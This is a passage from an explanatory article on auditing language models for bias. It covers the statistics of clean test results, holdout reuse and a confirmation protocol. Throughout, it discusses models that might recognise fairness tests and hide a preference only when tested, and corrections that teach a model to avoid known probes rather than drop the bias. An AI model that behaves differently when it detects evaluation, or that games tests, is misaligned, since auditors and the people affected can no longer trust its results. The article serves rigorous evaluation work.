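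Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised tests in hiring, lending and medical triage. Their replication found no significant difference in 36 comparisons. They asked five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four applications, with ties allowed. In the open version, the four applications were identical except for names that signalled race. In the disguised version, the applications varied in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level across the experiment. Two control versions contained no racial contrast.

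Afterwards, the researchers showed each model its own request and asked what the request had been for. The model either answered in its own words or chose from a list that included a fairness test. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Set of four applications | All four tied | "Fairness test", own words | "Fairness test", from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names signal different races | 100 | 89 | 100 |
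| Identical, only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Varied quality, names signal different races | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Varied quality, names from one group | 0 | 5 | 74 |

The models recognised the standard form of bias test almost every time. But ranking the applications equally doesn't prove that they hid a preference, because four identical applications deserve equal ranks. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Recognition and identical text always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

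A question that lists possible answers can easily exaggerate how aware models are of being tested. Models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the sets with no racial contrast, probably because the option suggested the idea. *EvalDetectBench* reports that prompts that detect awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

In the disguised hiring test, the models rarely described a fairness test in their own words, yet no racial penalty appeared. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out an average penalty of more than 0.052 rank positions for Black candidates. This is evidence against the idea that these models treat applicants equally only when they notice a test. The limits on the possible penalty were looser for lending and triage, so a small penalty could exist there.

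The result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who tested older models with much longer prompts. The newer study used 12 short profiles per field, with names as the only cue and no company details. The models it tested could still respond to race in a prompt that resembles a real vacancy.

### Corrections that carry over

The internal edit is the best example of a correction that worked beyond the form of bias used to build it. Its race direction came from synthetic scenarios, but it reduced gaps in real résumés, for more than one employer, and when colleges rather than names signalled race. BiasUnlearn, Liu and colleagues' method, also brought scores close to the ideal on a benchmark it had not used in training.

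Other corrections did not carry over as well. Wallace and colleagues saw no gain on HANS after 20 rounds of new examples. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with their corrected versions on familiar and unfamiliar story prompts. It scored the bias of the resulting text from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

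| Model | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.395 | 0.454 |
| Debiased version | 0.389 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.289 | 0.452 |
| Version that corrects its own answers | 0.395 | 0.437 |

The debiased DeepSeek model did slightly better than the original on familiar prompts and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, as we would expect from probe avoidance. The self-correcting version of the Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than the original on familiar prompts and a little better on unfamiliar ones.

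These differences are mostly small, and the unfamiliar prompts were also more toxic. The debiased DeepSeek model may therefore have had trouble with offensive material in general, whether or not it resembled the prompts used to develop the correction. Separating the effect of toxicity from that of unfamiliarity would require unfamiliar prompts that are no more toxic than the familiar ones.

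## What a round without failures can establish

Suppose a developer corrects the model that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, and 300 new sentences with negation turn up no errors. The model may still fail on some sentences of this kind. If its failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that fits the result with 95% confidence:

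$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 tests in a round, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, which is three divided by the number of tests. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

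The tests have to be independent. If the 300 sentences come from ten templates, and the model treats all sentences from the same template alike, the developer has effectively run ten tests and the limit rises to 26%.

The limit also covers only the inputs this generator produces, in the proportions it produces them. If the generator writes short sentences about shops, 300 passes put no limit on the failure rate for legal contracts.

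### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

The résumé screener needs another calculation, because some of its decisions flip by chance and a single pair can't count as a failure. Suppose a test of 1,000 counterfactual pairs produces 45 flips in favour of White names and 45 in favour of Black names. The measured gap is zero, and McNemar's test finds nothing. But the gap has a standard error of

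$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{90}}{1000} \approx 0.95 \text{ points}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the flips in each direction. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The preference for White names that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo was 2.12 points, so a test of this size could barely rule out the best-documented bias of this kind.

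A significance test assumes there is no bias and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough, so a developer can pass by collecting too little data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes equivalence testing for compliance audits because it reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable gap. The test assumes the real gap is at least that large, and the model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing a model at 5%.

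The table applies both tests to invented results, with a margin of 1 point.

| Pairs | Flips each way | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 and 45 | 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | No difference found | Fail |
| 10,000 | 450 and 450 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No difference found | Pass |
| 10,000 | 550 and 350 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Difference found | Fail |
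| 100,000 | 4,650 and 4,350 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Difference found | Pass |

The last row shows the opposite problem with significance tests. With enough data, they flag even a gap that nobody would act on.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models rated hiring candidates from 1 to 5 and scored those with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The 95% interval just excluded zero (0.002 to 0.092) before correction for multiple testing. The equivalence test put the advantage below 0.084 points, inside a margin of 0.090 taken from an earlier study. The models may well have had a small preference, but it was smaller than the one the earlier study reported.

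Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If 9% of pairs flip and the true gap is zero, a developer needs about 7,700 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. That figure assumes the developer counts the flips. Treating the two halves of each pair as unrelated samples would require more than five times as many pairs for a screener that accepts half of all applicants. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, finds that the choice between these methods changes the required sample by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

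Somebody still has to choose the margin, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the data can always pick one that passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by publishing the tightest margin its data support. For the 45 and 45 flips, that margin would be 1.6 points. Readers can then decide whether that is small enough, but a developer deciding on a release needs a limit in advance.

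### The probability of bias after a clean result

Neither calculation gives the probability that the model is biased. That also depends on how likely a bias was before the test and how often the test would find one. Let $\pi$ be the starting probability, $d$ the share of biases that the test detects, and $f$ the share of unbiased models that it flags by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{bias} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

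As an illustration, suppose there is an even chance that a bias is present, and the test finds 85% of biases and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that a bias is present is $0.075/0.575$, or 13%. The 85% is the share of planted biases that the pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues found, while the absence of false alarms is an assumption.

Now suppose the developer has used this same test to correct the model, and the correction mostly taught the model to pass it. If the test now detects only 20% of the remaining biases, the same clean result leaves a probability of $0.4/0.9$, or 44%, that the model is still biased. The result is almost worthless, although the test report would look the same.

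| Starting probability of bias | Test detects 85% | Test detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 44% |
| 80% | 38% | 76% |

Even odds may be too optimistic for a model in which the developer has already found a bias, because Chand and colleagues found that corrections often fail.

The choice of prior, meaning what is assumed about the failure rate before testing, matters most when a test finds no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can then give conflicting answers, and recommends using whatever is already known. For example, after 300 tests without a failure, a common neutral prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 0.33%, while another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%.

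A second clean round may add less evidence than it seems to. If each round had an independent 85% chance of finding the bias, a second clean round would reduce the probability that the bias is present from 13% to about 2%. But if the test always finds some kinds of bias and never finds others, repeating it leaves the probability at 13%.

### Why a test wears out

A test's statistical guarantees depend on nobody having used the test to build the model, even to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 50 strengths of a correction on the same 1,000 pairs, and every version has a true gap of 2 points. If the chance errors in the measured gaps are independent, the smallest measured gap will typically be near zero. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 1.3 points.

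In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 to hold out for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on fresh data. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data.

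At the time, the only approach known to be safe was to collect a new holdout set whenever a decision depended on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues proposed a cheaper one, called Thresholdout, in which an algorithm stands between the developer and the holdout set:

1. The developer measures something on the training data, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares this with the value on the holdout set, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
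3. If the two values are close, it only confirms the training result.
4. If they aren't, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false 63%. The experiment used less strict settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work outside its formal guarantee, but not how far developers can rely on it there.

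In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a similar idea for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. To test it, they submitted random answers and combined the ones that happened to score well. The combination scored much better than chance on an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, but no better than chance on 8,000 other labels. The Ladder's scores stayed close to the true accuracy.

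Reusing a test doesn't always do this much damage. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a real competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version is clearly better are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

A developer can apply the same principle to a bias test by limiting what it reveals. Dwork and colleagues show that if a fixed version has a probability $\beta$ of passing by luck, a version built after seeing $k$ bits of information about the test data has a probability of at most $2^k\beta$. With $\beta = 5\%$, this bound exceeds 100% after five yes-or-no answers, so it guarantees nothing. But if the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, each new attempt can follow only an unbroken run of fails. Because only one history is possible before each attempt, the same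 argument shows that the total risk over $m$ attempts is at most $m\beta$. Five attempts with $\beta = 1\%$ then carry a total risk of at most 5%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts its answers to yes or no, for researchers who want to confirm findings before publishing them.

Fresh data from the same generator makes the results independent of earlier decisions again, so the confidence limits hold, but only for that generator's inputs. A model that has learned to handle thirty templates will also pass new sentences from those templates. In the Bayesian example, if the correction taught the screener only to ignore names, new name swaps would leave the detection rate at 20%. Thresholdout and the Ladder have the same limitation, because they protect an estimate for only one kind of data.

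### Estimating the biases nobody has found yet

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the species they have seen exactly once. If a sample contains $N$ observations and $N_1$ species appear once, the probability that the next observation is a new species is roughly

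$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

A developer could treat each kind of bias as a species and each model failure as a sighting. If a round produces 200 failures and ten kinds of bias appear only once, about 5% of further failures should be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't give the number of missing kinds, which could be one or a hundred.

The estimate also assumes that every observation is a random draw from the same unchanging population, and the loop violates this in several ways. Writers who earn a bonus for each failure repeat the tricks that work. If they write one variation of each of the 200 failures, there are 400 failures and no kind appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though nobody has searched for new kinds. A generator rewarded for novelty raises the estimate instead, because it avoids repeats. Correction removes some kinds of failure and may create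 others, so counts from before a correction describe a different population.

The result also depends on how people sort the failures. In the hiring results of Arcuschin and colleagues, six attributes tested gender in slightly different ways. Counting these as six kinds of bias could give a much higher estimate than counting them as one.

The formula can't be used after a clean round, because it becomes zero divided by zero. It is best used before any correction, on failures from a random sample of a generator's tests. Even then, the estimate leaves out any kind of bias that the generator would never test.

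### A confirmation protocol

A developer who thinks a correction has worked needs a final test that was not used to make the correction. The protocol in the table combines methods that researchers have so far mostly used separately. It starts from the four explanations for a pass: the model no longer uses the attribute, it avoids the known probes, it evades the topic, or it has overcorrected.

| Step | What it tests | What remains untested |
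|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the pass criteria in advance | Whether the pass is luck or the result of a convenient choice of margin | Whether the people affected would accept the margin |
| 2. Write the examples with a held-out generator | Probe avoidance that depends on the earlier writers' habits | Biases that both generators overlook |
| 3. Use new cues and contexts | Probe avoidance, evasion and overcorrection | Cues, groups and situations outside the test |
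| 4. Plant biases in copies of the model | Whether the test is too weak to find a bias | Natural biases unlike the planted ones |
| 5. Test an uncorrected control | Whether the model would have passed without the correction | Why the correction worked |
| 6. Block the attribute inside the model | Whether the model still uses the attribute | Information that the block doesn't reach |
| 7. Repeat after each update | Whether the pass still describes the current model | Changes between tests |

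The developer sets the pass criteria before anyone runs the test by writing down the margin, the cues, the number of pairs and the number of permitted attempts. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting data and their equivalence margins before running the follow-up tests that used them. They took the margins from published effects, which suits a replication. For a hiring tool, the margin should depend on the harm a gap would cause. A gap of 1 percentage point would change about 1,000 decisions for every 100,000 applicants from a group.

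If the screener must pass on every cue, the developer doesn't need a stricter threshold for each one, because a single real gap is enough to fail the screener. But requiring every pass makes an unbiased screener more likely to fail by chance. With three cues and 7,700 pairs per cue, it would pass all three only about half the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 10,700 pairs per cue.

A **held-out generator** is one that nobody has used for correction. It could be a language model from another developer, or a group of people who had no part in earlier rounds. The people who correct the model never see its examples and learn only the verdict. If the screener is a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers, the testers also need the developer to agree not to store the examples or train on them.

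Keeping a generator held out gets harder after a failure, because the developer will want to see the examples to fix the problem. Once the developer has seen them, the generator is no longer held out, and the next confirmation needs a different one. Language models from different companies may also share blind spots, so changing the supplier doesn't guarantee new kinds of examples.

For the résumé screener, the new examples could signal race through alumni networks and include details about a real employer, as Karvonen and Marks did. To detect overcorrection and evasion, the test should measure gaps in both directions and include pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

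Each group has to receive the same applications in every part of the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the ratings for Black candidates appeared to drop by 0.32 points relative to White candidates, but the Black names in that part of the data happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. The order of candidates also matters, since the one listed first gained 0.11 rank positions on average, more than any demographic effect on the same measure.

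A colleague plants known biases in some copies of the model and leaves the others alone, without telling the testers which is which. The biased copies show how often the test detects a bias, and the others show how often it raises a false alarm. Both rates can go into the Bayesian formula.

The planted biases should be about as large as the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to rankings they had already collected. Their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. They conclude that the analysis can reliably detect gaps of 0.25 or more, but the published effects in dispute were smaller than 0.10. Adding gaps to the results also tests only the statistics, whereas planting a bias in the model itself tests the written examples too.

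Even then, a few dozen planted biases give only a rough detection rate. Arcuschin and colleagues found 34 of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 94%. In the example with even odds, the probability of bias after a round without failures would then be between 6% and 23%.

As a control, the testers run the same examples on the model from before the correction. If it also passes, the new test doesn't detect the original bias, so the corrected model's pass is no evidence that the correction worked. Testing a copy retrained without the correction helps separate the correction's effect from the effect of retraining.

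Testers with access to the model's internals can block its representation of race and count how many decisions change. Any edit disturbs the model a little, so they should also make an equally large edit in a random direction for comparison. Testers without such access should state that they skipped this check.

### When the model changes

A pass applies only to the version tested. Fan and colleagues also considered a pass mark set at the median score on each of their five benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least four of the eight updates they studied changed the result from pass to fail or from fail to pass. A median pass mark makes such changes especially likely, and eight updates is a small sample, but in this study one version's pass was a poor guide to whether the next would pass.

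Commercial models can change without the companies that use them knowing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. A year after the first audit, the providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

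The preference appeared in all 16 of Facchini's model runs, including those with replacement models. A developer who switches to a provider's next model should therefore expect the old bias to persist in some form, and start the Bayesian calculation with the probability of bias above 50%.

Facchini recommends auditing again whenever the model changes and recording the model version with every answer. Auditors could use these records to tell when to test again, but only if providers report every change. The notice that providers promised ranged from zero to six months, and they failed to give the promised notice in both cases Facchini could check. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.
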